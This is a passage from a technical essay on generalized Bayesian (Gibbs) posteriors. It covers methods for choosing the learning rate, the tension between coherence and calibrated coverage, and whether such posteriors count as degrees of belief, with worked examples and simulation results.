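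The F-distribution is also a lenient standard here because it describes a single random allocation, and there are nearly a billion ways to sort 16 states into three groups and 18 elections into three periods. Even if the votes had no pattern, some of these would reduce the loss by more than 4.7% by chance. In the real data, the loss fell by 70%, so the votes clearly have some pattern.

### Matching the posterior variance to the sampling variance

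A more systematic approach chooses w so that the posterior is as wide as the variation in θ̂ from one data set to another. For a single parameter, this takes only a few lines. Let K be the variance, over observations, of the slope of the loss at the target θ*. The summed slope is zero at θ̂, and moving from θ* to θ̂ changes it by about nJ(θ̂ − θ*). Therefore

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −(sum of the slopes at θ*) / (nJ).

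The sum of n independent slopes has variance nK, so θ̂ has variance K/(nJ²). The posterior variance is 1/(wnJ), and the two are equal when

**w = J/K.**

Doubling the loss doubles J and quadruples K, which halves w and leaves the posterior unchanged. The posterior therefore doesn't depend on the units of the loss. For the squared loss, J is 2 and K is 4σ², so w is again 1/(2σ²). Under the log loss with a correct model, J and K are equal and w is 1. If the model is misspecified, J and K generally differ. For example, if a normal model assumes a variance of 1 and the data have a variance of 5, then w is 0.2.

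For a median, the loss is |θ − x|. Its slope is 1 for observations below θ and −1 for those above, so K is 1 at the median m. The slope of the risk is the probability below θ minus the probability above it, or 2F(θ) − 1, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the data. The slope of this expression is twice the density f, so

w = J/K = 2f(m).

For normal data, f(m) is about 0.40/σ and w is about 0.80/σ. For the Laplace density ½ exp(−|x − θ|), f(m) is 1/2 and w is 1, which agrees with Bayes's rule. For normal data, the unit-information rule with a normal prior gives a w of 0.63/σ, which makes the intervals about 13% too long.

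Setting w = 1 by default can be much worse. If the data are normal with σ = 1, a nominal 95% interval covers the median about 92% of the time in large samples. Recording the same data in millimetres instead of centimetres raises σ to 10 and reduces the coverage to 42%.

For the median, this approach reintroduces only one part of a model, the density of incomes at the median. That is far less than a full distribution and doesn't involve the upper tail. Suppose 2% of households in a city have incomes within 1,000 of the median. The density there is about 0.02/2,000, or 0.00001, so w is 0.00002. With a sample of 400 households, the posterior standard deviation is 2,500. But estimating a density at a point takes more data than estimating a variance. The curvature can't be estimated by averaging the second derivative of |θ − x| over the observations, because that derivative is zero wherever it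 exists.

### Several parameters

With several parameters, J and K become matrices. The posterior covariance is J⁻¹/(wn), while the covariance of θ̂ is the sandwich covariance, J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n. The two can agree only if J is a multiple of K. Otherwise, the posterior covariance has the wrong shape, and changing w only scales it up or down.

Lyddon and colleagues approach the problem through a procedure that needs no learning rate, the loss-likelihood bootstrap. It gives the observations random weights, finds the θ that minimises the weighted loss, and repeats this many times. The resulting collection of θ values has approximately the sandwich covariance in large samples, but the procedure has no place for a prior. Lyddon and colleagues therefore keep the Gibbs posterior and choose w so that both distributions contain the same total information, which they measure by the trace of the inverse covariance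 matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). This gives

w = tr(JK⁻¹J)/tr(J),

which is J/K for one parameter. They tested the method on simulated data and on the credit records of 1,000 customers, where it classified about as accurately as a standard support vector machine. They didn't report how often the intervals covered the target.

Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, compares the two distributions by the slopes of their log densities. The method minimises the average squared difference between the slopes, with a matrix M that sets how much each direction counts, and the result is

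w = tr(JM)/tr(KM).

If all directions count equally, w is tr(J)/tr(K). Onizuka proves that this is never larger than the value from information matching. Taking M = J⁻¹ instead minimises the KL divergence of the sampling distribution from the posterior.

Onizuka's two-variance example shows why no choice of M solves the problem. Two independent normal measurements have variances 1 and 5, and the loss is half the squared distance from the pair of means, so J is the identity matrix and K has 1 and 5 on its diagonal. The table gives the large-sample coverage of nominal 95% intervals for each mean.

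| Choice of w | w | Coverage, variance 1 | Coverage, variance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the mean with variance 1 | 1 | 95% | 62% |
| Information matching | 0.6 | 98.9% | 74% |
| Weighted Fisher divergence, equal weights | 0.33 | 99.9% | 87% |
| Correct for the mean with variance 5 | 0.2 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

An interval for the difference between the two means needs a different value of w. The posterior variance of the difference is 2/(wn) and its sampling variance is 6/n, so w should be 1/3. For this loss, rescaling each measurement by its own standard deviation would remove the conflict, but there is no such simple fix for a regression with noise of uneven size.

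Onizuka simulated a regression of that kind with four coefficients. With 100 observations, nominal 95% regions covered the coefficients 91.9% of the time under the equal-weights rule and 45.3% under information matching. With 1,000 observations, coverage was 92.2% and 78.6%. When the noise was uniform, both methods did reasonably well.

### Calibrating coverage directly

If the aim is coverage, the statistician can choose w by estimating coverage directly. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (Syring and Martin, 2015) describes an algorithm for this. The algorithm treats the observed data as the population and θ̂ as the known target. It draws new data sets of the same size from the observed data with replacement, computes a 95% posterior region for each at a trial value of w, and counts how many regions contain θ̂. It lowers w to widen the regions if too few contain θ̂, raises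 w if too many do, and repeats the process until the proportion is close to 95%.

This method accounts for the prior and the sample size, which the large-sample formula J/K ignores. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that it requires a lot of computation, because every trial value needs a new posterior for every resampled data set. In Onizuka's analysis of 88 house sales, it took 132 seconds, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for the formulas. It took nearly 26 minutes on a data set of 915 biochemists. For the house sales, it gave w = 0.545, while the equal-weights rule gave 0.711 and information matching gave 1.2. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) reduces the computation by replacing the resampling with continuous random weights on the original observations.

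Lyddon and colleagues object that the method replaces choosing w with choosing a region to calibrate. Onizuka similarly points out that calibrating regions at the 80% level can give a different posterior from calibrating them at the 95% level. If there is only one parameter and the posterior and the distribution of θ̂ are both normal, every level gives the same w. The objection is stronger in small samples or with several parameters.

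Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, accepts that w has to be specific to one quantity, such as a single coefficient, and tries to find it cheaply. The method starts from a posterior at any trial w. Giving observation i slightly more weight changes the posterior mean of the quantity at a rate of −w times its posterior covariance with that observation's loss. These covariances come from the same posterior sample, so nothing has to be refitted. Let W be the sum of the squared rates after subtracting their average. W estimates how much the posterior mean would vary between data sets. If U is the posterior variance of the quantity, the new learning rate is

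w × U/W.

For a mean with squared loss and a flat prior, U is 1/(2wn) and W is s²/n, so the first update gives exactly 1/(2s²) from any starting point. In general the update is approximate, but it requires no second derivatives, so the same calculation works for medians.

Tanaka compared the methods on 1,000 simulated data sets for each sample size. The table shows the results for a single target quantity in a regression with uneven noise, at a nominal coverage of 95%.

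| Method | Coverage, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 800 | Median seconds, n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 30.7% | 26.4% | 0.205 |
| Information matching | 53.9% | 67.9% | 0.003 |
| Weighted Fisher divergence, equal weights | 79.1% | 79.8% | 0.001 |
| Weighted Fisher divergence, weighted for the target | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.001 |
| Coverage calibration | 91.4% | 94.7% | 0.384 |
| Infinitesimal jackknife, one update | 92.9% | 95.6% | 0.692 |

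The three methods that did well were the three that calibrated the interval being measured, so the comparison partly favors them. Tanaka's method needed two posteriors, compared with thousands for coverage calibration, but it wasn't always faster. Its weakest result was for median regression, where its coverage was 90.4% with 100 observations and 93.7% with 800. Coverage calibration stayed at about 95%, but with 800 observations it took 12 seconds, compared with 0.9 for Tanaka's method.

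### Choosing w for prediction

SafeBayes did badly in the table because it is meant for prediction. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, designed it for cases where the ordinary posterior settles on bad predictions. In their simplest example, a fair coin decides how each data point arises. After heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is normal noise around zero. After tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The best prediction is the horizontal line y = 0. But with 100 observations, the ordinary posterior overfits badly if the model assumes equal noise everywhere and allows polynomials up to degree 50. The posterior does well without the points at the origin, even though those points lie on the correct line.

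An average of many predictive distributions can have a lower log loss than any single distribution in the model. The posterior can therefore spread over complicated curves that each predict badly but whose average has a low log loss. Choosing the learning rate w to maximise the probability of the data favours such posteriors and gives a w near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this Bayesian way of learning w didn't cure the overfitting.

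SafeBayes scores the curves individually. For each candidate w, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the earlier observations, and averages the loss of θ on the next observation over that posterior. It then picks the w with the smallest total loss. In the polynomial example, it chose a w of about 0.4 and predicted well. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether the same failure occurs in real data.

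The same score gives poor intervals in simple problems. Suppose we estimate a mean with squared loss and a flat prior. After n observations, a random draw from the posterior has an expected loss of (x̄ − x)² + 1/(2wn) on the next observation x. Only the second term depends on w, and it falls as w rises, so SafeBayes picks the largest value on its list regardless of the data. This is probably why its intervals had only 51% to 54% coverage in Tanaka's regression with uniform noise.

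Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed choosing w with a posterior predictive check, which compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. Their rule picks the smallest w at which the check doesn't reject the model at the 10% level, and they reported promising results for a model of how word meanings change. Le (2026) shows in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that the rule can't work in ordinary normal regression. If the variance is known and the prior is flat, w doesn't change the fitted coefficients, and the check measures how far simulated data fall from the predictions of the same coefficients that generated them, so the p-value is the same at every w.

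If the variance is unknown and has the usual reference prior, the p-value depends on w, the sample size and the number of coefficients, but not on the data. The choice of w is therefore known before data collection, and it is usually the smallest value on the list. In Le's example with 80 observations, the chosen w was 0.1, and nominal 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new observations while being 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as necessary. Informative priors make the p-value depend on the data, but Le attributes this to tension between the prior and the data, not to the check detecting a bad model.

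For such cases, Le recommends choosing w by how well the posterior predicts held-out data, and cites Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) on Bayesian inference for the learning rate. This is consistent with Martin and Syring, because held-out data become informative about w once someone specifies a score for predictions. Scoring by log predictive density requires a probability model for the observations, which a user of the absolute loss may not have.

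### The conflict between coherence and calibration

The methods disagree partly because they have different aims, some of which are incompatible. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper leaves a single constant w for every prior and data set. If a statistician instead estimates w separately for each batch, updating on two batches in turn puts w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ in the exponent, while updating on both at once puts w₁₂(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) there. Unless the two losses are related, these expressions agree for every θ only if all three learning rates are equal.

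Updating on two batches in turn can give a very different posterior from updating on all the data at once. Suppose we use squared loss, a flat prior and w = 1/(2s²), where s² is the variance of the data used in each update. The first batch is 9 and 11, and the second is 10 and 30. Their variances are 1 and 100, so the learning rates are 0.5 and 0.005. Updating on the first batch and then the second gives a posterior with mean 10.1 and standard deviation 0.70. The four observations together have a mean of 15 and a variance of 75.5, so updating on them all at once gives a posterior with mean 15 and standard deviation 4.3.

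The order of the batches still matters if the statistician re-estimates w from all the data so far at each step, because the first batch keeps the weight it received earlier. The posterior mean is 10.1 if the batch of 9 and 11 comes first and 14.3 if it comes second. Keeping all the data and restarting from the original prior whenever w changes would remove this dependence on order. But the statistician could then no longer use each posterior as the prior for the next batch, which is what batch coherence was meant to allow.

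This conflict fades when there is one parameter and a lot of data. J/K doesn't depend on the sample size, so estimates of w from large batches of similar data will be close to each other. The conflict with worst-case bounds on future loss persists, because those bounds are smallest when w shrinks like 1/√n. If w equals J/K at 100 observations and then shrinks at that rate, it will be a tenth of J/K at 10,000 observations. The intervals will then be about three times too long, so they will almost always cover the target but be much less precise than the data allow.

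With several parameters, more data don't remove the conflict. Calibrating each quantity separately gives each its own posterior, and the resulting probabilities may be inconsistent with each other. In the two-variance example, the intervals for the two means and for their difference come from three different joint distributions for the same two means. If a single posterior is used for every quantity, some of its intervals will have the wrong coverage.

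A statistician with one main question can get close to both coherence and calibration by estimating w from a pilot sample and then keeping it fixed. All later updates are then coherent, and the intervals have roughly the right coverage as long as the later data resemble the pilot. But if the measurements become noisier halfway through the study, restoring the coverage requires changing w, which violates batch coherence.

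## Whether the result is a belief

A well-chosen learning rate can give intervals the right coverage, but it doesn't make posterior probabilities degrees of belief. Bissiri and colleagues hold that they are degrees of belief anyway, calling the Gibbs posterior a "valid coherent representation of subjective uncertainty" about the target. On their view, if the posterior gives a 95% probability that a city's median income lies in some interval, the statistician should be 95% sure that it does.

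McAlinn and Takanashi think this is right only in special cases. They define a belief posterior as a conditional belief derived from a joint probability model of θ and the data, and a decision posterior as a randomised decision rule that someone chooses after seeing the data. If a decision posterior gives a 95% interval, the rule would pick a value in that interval 95% of the time. Both sides accept the formula and agree that the log loss of a correct model gives a belief, but they disagree about other losses.

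### When a loss is a likelihood

Theorem 1 of McAlinn and Takanashi fixes w and the prior. It states that the Gibbs posterior equals an ordinary Bayesian posterior for every x if and only if there are a family of probability distributions p_θ(x) and a function c(x) such that

ℓ(θ,x) = −(1/w) log p_θ(x) + c(x).

If the two posteriors agree for a given x, the ratio of p_θ(x) to exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} must be the same for every θ, so we can write it as a(x). Taking logarithms gives the formula, with c(x) = (1/w) log a(x). Conversely, if the formula holds, the posteriors agree because c(x) doesn't involve θ and cancels against Z.

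The absolute loss matched a Laplace model at w = 1, and it passes this test at every w because the area under exp(−w|x − θ|) is 2/w for any θ. The squared loss also passes, and it corresponds to a normal density with variance 1/(2w). Two of the most common losses therefore give posteriors that someone with a probability model could hold as beliefs.

The zero-one loss on binary labels passes too. Here θ is a classifier, and the loss is 1 if it predicts the wrong label and 0 otherwise. The exponential is 1 for the predicted label and e^(−w) for the other, so the sum over the two labels is 1 + e^(−w) for every classifier. Dividing by this sum gives a model in which the best classifier errs with probability 1/(1 + e^w), or 12% at w = 2. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, describe this as label noise. They point out that a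 prior over classifiers becomes a conventional Bayesian prior only when combined with such a noise model, because a classifier alone doesn't assign probabilities to the data.

The theorem shows that someone could hold the posterior as a belief, not that the statistician does. In Jiang and Tanner's logistic regression example, the best classifier errs an eighth of the time, which corresponds to w = log 7, or about 1.95, in the label-noise model. That model assumes that errors are equally likely at every input, but the classifier is always wrong at x = −1 and never wrong elsewhere. Someone who knew where the errors occur would not accept the model, even though the posterior is formally Bayesian.

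A false noise model can also make predictions permanently worse. Grünwald and Langford construct a problem with infinitely many classifiers, the best of which is wrong 20% of the time. Predictions from the Bayesian posterior are wrong almost 36% of the time, however much data there is. The inferior classifiers are right on easy inputs and guess on hard ones, and there are so many that one of them will classify every example in any finite data set correctly. Their prior probabilities fall slowly enough that this classifier outweighs the best one in the posterior. This can't happen with a finite set of classifiers.

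### Correcting the normalisation check

To find out whether a loss passes, McAlinn and Takanashi offer a check in Corollary 1. Compute

A(θ) = ∫ exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} dx.

If A(θ) is finite and the same for every θ, dividing by it gives a likelihood, as in the cases above. The corollary also states the converse, that no likelihood exists if A(θ) is infinite or varies with θ, but the converse is false.

One counterexample has w = 1 and the loss −log N(x;θ,1) + x², where N(x;θ,1) is the normal density with mean θ and variance 1. The x² term cancels against Z, so the posterior is the ordinary one for normal data. But A(θ) is exp(−θ²/3)/√3, which falls from 0.58 at θ = 0 to 0.15 at θ = 2. Dropping the terms without θ from the normal log loss also leaves the posterior unchanged, but the loss becomes θ²/2 − θx, for which A(θ) is infinite.

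The proof of Theorem 1 contains the missing piece, the factor a(x), which the corollary leaves out. The corrected condition is that some positive function a(x) satisfies

**∫ a(x) exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} dx = 1 for every θ that the prior allows,**

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete data. In the counterexample, a(x) = exp(x²) works.

The condition has a more intuitive form. Let Z(x) be the normalising constant for data x, and let m(x) = a(x)Z(x). Then m is a probability distribution over data sets, and the posterior averaged over m equals the prior. A Gibbs posterior is therefore a belief posterior if some distribution over data sets leaves the person's probabilities unchanged on average. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) derives a matching constraint for decision-makers subject to a KL penalty. Their choice probabilities are true conditional probabilities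 only if the log ratio of new to old probabilities comes from a single joint distribution.

The squared loss fails this condition for yes-or-no data. Suppose the long-run frequency of ones can be 0, 1/2 or 1, with equal prior probabilities, and w = 1. After observing a 0, the weights of the three values are 1, 0.779 and 0.368. After observing a 1, the same weights apply in reverse order. Either way, the probability that the frequency is 1/2 rises from 0.333 to 0.363, so its average over the next observation is 0.363 however likely a 0 or a 1 is. Under the log loss, this probability stays at 0.333 after either observation.

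McAlinn and Takanashi use the earlier loss x²/(2σ²) as their own example of a decision posterior. Their conclusion is right, but they compare the loss with the normal log loss, which rules out only the normal model. No other model works either, because exp{−wx²/(2σ²)} rises with σ for every nonzero x. Whatever a(x) is, a larger σ gives a larger total over x, so the totals can't all be 1.

The answer can also depend on which values the prior allows. If we cap the absolute loss at 5, A(θ) is infinite. But if θ can only be −1 or 1, any a(x) that is symmetric around zero and has a finite area can be scaled to give both values a total of 1, so a likelihood exists. If θ can be any real number, no a(x) works, because values of θ far from most of the area under a(x) get a smaller total than values near it.

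### The point-mass argument

McAlinn and Takanashi also argue against treating the spread of the posterior as the outcome of ordinary rational choice. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's main axiom, independence, someone who prefers ν to ρ must also prefer a lottery that gives ν with some probability, and a third option otherwise, to the same lottery with ρ in place of ν. Preferences that satisfy this and the other axioms rank each ν by an average, ∫u(θ) ν(dθ). An average can't exceed the largest value of u, so putting all the probability on the best θ is always optimal. A wider distribution can do equally well only if several values of θ are tied for best.

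The Gibbs objective avoids this because the KL term isn't linear in ν, so the objective violates independence. In the running example (data 1, 2 and 9, absolute loss, w = 1), the objective is 9.00 for the uniform prior on 1, 2 and 4, and 9.10 for putting all the probability on 2. Lower values are better, so the prior is preferred. If each option is mixed half and half with certainty on 1, the objective becomes 9.23 for the mixture with the prior and 8.91 for the mixture with certainty on 2, which reverses the preference.

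Bissiri and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern to support their claim that expected loss is the only choice for the objective's first term. But adding the KL term makes the whole objective violate the axiom behind this claim, so the KL term needs a separate justification.

One defence is to treat the KL term as real effort spent processing information. Ortega notes that preferences over randomised policies become linear again if that effort counts as one of the consequences. This suits an agent with limited computing power. It is less convincing for a statistician estimating a median, who loses nothing when a belief moves away from the prior.

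McAlinn and Takanashi give up independence. They assume, rather than derive, that people trade expected loss against a penalty, as in some economic models of choice, and use their separability axiom only to select KL as the penalty. Taken literally, one of their other axioms conflicts with this assumption, because it makes any distribution with a lower expected loss at least as good. In the running example, it would rank certainty on 2 ahead of the prior. The axiom presumably applies only to candidates with equal penalties.

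Someone who wants the result to be a belief has a better reply, which is that a report of a belief isn't a lottery. A forecaster who is unsure about rain reports a 50% chance instead of tossing a coin to decide whether to announce certain rain or certain sunshine. The average of two reports is a third report, so axioms about lotteries don't force the report to be a point mass. Under Bernardo's logarithmic score, the best report is whatever the person actually believes, however uncertain. Bissiri and colleagues describe reporting a belief as an action, so they could give this reply. But they average the loss under ν because they treat ν as a lottery, and the reply would remove that reason.

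They can instead derive the posterior from their five assumptions about updating, which don't mention preferences, and the point-mass argument doesn't apply to that derivation. Under those assumptions, the posterior stays spread out because a finite difference in loss can only multiply the odds by a finite factor.

 

The derivation of the Gibbs posterior assumes that the prior and the loss alone determine a posterior. The same assumptions also work for the possibility functions of Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, so they can't show that the resulting numbers are probabilities at which someone should bet.

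The point-mass argument also creates a difficulty for reading the Gibbs posterior as a decision rule. An ordinary Bayesian with a wide posterior still picks the single action with the lowest expected loss and has no need to randomise, so anyone who reads it this way has to explain why the rule should be random. The spread is easier to explain if the Gibbs posterior is a belief, because we expect a belief based on limited data to be spread out.

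*Position* (2025) goes further and argues that even Bayes's rule, viewed as the solution of an optimisation problem, provides no measure of uncertainty. On this view, a 95% interval means only that 95% of an ensemble of candidate values lie inside it. This is a fair objection to relying on optimisation alone, and Bissiri and colleagues similarly say that minimising a PAC-Bayes bound doesn't justify calling the minimiser a belief. But ordinary Bayes can also be justified by its joint probability model, which the objection doesn't address.

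### Why Z is not evidence between losses

Under Bayes's rule, Z is m(x), and the ratio of two models' values of Z is the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one model over the other. The ratio of Z for two losses may not have this meaning.

McAlinn and Takanashi prove that adding terms that depend only on the data to the losses can make the ratio of their Z values any positive number without changing either posterior. In the running example, Z is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ under the absolute loss and 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ under the squared loss, which looks like overwhelming evidence for the absolute loss. Subtracting 38, the smallest summed squared loss on these data, from the summed squared loss of every θ leaves the posterior unchanged but raises Z to 0.33. The ratio then favours the squared loss by about 2,000 to 1.

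Such shifts occur in practice, for example in empirical likelihood, a method that puts probabilities pᵢ on the n observations themselves. Its two standard conventions sum log pᵢ and log(npᵢ), so the totals differ by n log n. With 100 observations and w = 1, switching between them changes Z by a factor of 10²⁰⁰.

Changing the scale of the loss does not cause the same problem, although McAlinn and Takanashi say it does. If someone doubles the loss and halves w, wℓ stays the same, and so does Z.

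One possible remedy is to subtract the smallest loss from each side before comparing, which gives 0.50 for the absolute loss and 0.33 for the squared loss. These figures measure how much of the prior lies near the best value, but they no longer reflect how well that value fits. If someone mistypes the 9 as 900, the figure for the absolute loss is still 0.50.

Maximising Z over a setting of the loss can fail even without any shift. Jewson and Rossell consider Tukey's loss, which levels off beyond a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff lowers the loss for every θ, so Z is largest when the cutoff is zero, whatever the data. At a cutoff of zero, with the spread held fixed, the loss is the same for every θ, so the posterior equals the prior.

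Their alternative is the Hyvärinen score, which for a loss wℓ at an observation x is

−2wℓ″ + (wℓ′)²,

where the derivatives are with respect to x and lower scores are better. Constants disappear from it, so it doesn't matter whether exp(−wℓ) has a finite area. For the squared loss, the expected score at the mean is −4w + 4w²σ², which is smallest at w = 1/(2σ²), the value that also gives the right coverage. But a shift such as x² has non-zero derivatives, so it changes the score without changing the posterior. Jewson and Rossell accept this because they read exp(−wℓ) as a claim about which observations are more likely than others. Under Tukey's loss, for instance, all distant observations are equally likely. The score therefore works by bringing back part of a probability model. It also needs a loss that is smooth in x, which excludes the absolute loss.

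McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing predictions instead. Each posterior is used to forecast the next observation, and the forecasts are compared using a proper scoring rule. Adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data doesn't affect the comparison, because it doesn't change the posterior. But the method requires a predictive distribution for each value of θ, which a median alone doesn't provide.

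### The Bayes factor in the colon cancer study

Bissiri and colleagues computed what they call a general Bayes factor for each genetic marker in their colon cancer study. It compares a coefficient β drawn from its normal prior with a coefficient of exactly zero:

∫ exp{−wℓ(β,x)} π(β) dβ / exp{−wℓ(0,x)}, with w = 1.

The objection about shifts doesn't apply to this ratio, which compares two priors under the same loss and data. Adding c(x) to the loss multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp{−wc(x)}, which cancels.

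The Bayes factor still depends on w, so it is only as trustworthy as the choice of w. Suppose the loss for some marker is roughly quadratic, with its minimum at β = 0.30 and a standard error of 0.06 at w = 1. With the study's prior variance of 0.5, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is about 21,000 at w = 1 but only about 56 at w = 1/2.

This study has a stronger reason for w = 1 than the one the paper gives. With w = 1, the update meets the corrected condition, although Bissiri and colleagues say that their updates have no traditional Bayesian interpretation. At each death, the partial likelihood's probabilities for the patients at risk sum to 1 for every β. Let a(x) be any probability model for the times of the deaths and for which patients drop out, provided it doesn't involve β. Multiplying the partial likelihood by a(x) gives a complete joint distribution for the data. The posterior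 is then an ordinary belief posterior for someone who thinks that the timing of events carries no information about the coefficients, and the ratio is an ordinary Bayes factor. This generally fails at w = 1/2. For example, when two patients at risk carry different genotypes, no reweighting makes the square roots of their probabilities sum to 1 for every β.

### Betting, exchangeability and prediction without a joint model

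McAlinn and Takanashi's definition of a belief posterior requires conditioning on a joint model, and someone could reject that definition. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) treats conditioning as the extreme case in which a learner trusts an observation completely, so that learning it again changes nothing. With partial trust, repeating the observation keeps changing the belief, as it does in a Gibbs update. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) argues that a posterior can be coherent without a joint model, because it still satisfies batch coherence when the loss is additive and w is fixed.

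A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution, so bets placed at its odds at any one time cannot add up to a certain loss, but bets placed before and after an observation sometimes can. In the yes-or-no example, the squared loss raised the probability of 1/2 from 0.333 to 0.363 after either observation. Someone who treats these numbers as fair prices will sell a ticket for 33.3p that pays £1 if the target is 1/2, then buy it back for 36.3p after the observation, losing 3p whatever they observe. With finitely many values of θ and finitely many possible data sets, some trade of this kind exists whenever no weighted average of the possible posteriors equals the prior.

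Adjusting w doesn't solve this in general. At w = 2.44, the probability of 1/2 doesn't change after either observation, but if the frequency can also be 1/4 or 3/4, a guaranteed loss is possible again. Guaranteed losses are a serious problem for anyone who says the posterior is a belief in the full sense. Someone who reads it as a decision rule can refuse to trade at these prices, but then the 0.363 isn't a degree of confidence.

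Exchangeability is the belief that every ordering of the data is equally probable. De Finetti showed that someone with this belief about an infinite sequence acts as if the observations were independent draws from an unknown distribution, with a prior over what that distribution is. Beliefs about observable data therefore define the unknown quantity and determine its prior. A loss function doesn't assign probabilities to sequences of data, so the statistician has to form the prior on the target directly.

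A statistician who wants a belief posterior for a median without assuming a family such as the Laplace can put a prior on the whole distribution F₀. Every F₀ has a median, so the posterior for F₀ determines a posterior for the median. Luo and colleagues develop this non-parametric Bayesian approach for targets defined by a loss. In a common limiting case, the posterior places random weights on the observed values, with every division of the total weight equally likely. For the data 1, 2 and 9, the median is 1 if the weight on 1 exceeds a half, which has probability 1/4. The median is 9 with the same probability, which leaves 1/2 for 2. There is no learning rate to choose, because the loss only defines the target. However, this limit rules out every value that didn't appear in the data. Avoiding that requires specifying a real prior over distributions, which a Gibbs posterior was meant to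 avoid.

Prediction is weakest when θ gives little information about individual observations. Grünwald and van Ommen define the generalised posterior over predictors, which can be classifiers, regression functions or probability densities. Only the densities give probabilities for the next observation. A posterior for a median gives only bounds on these probabilities, and only if we read it as a belief. Suppose it gives a 90% probability that a city's median income is at most 50,000. If the median is at most 50,000, the next household's income is at most 50,000 with probability at least 1/2. If the median is higher, that probability is at most 1/2. The overall probability therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95.
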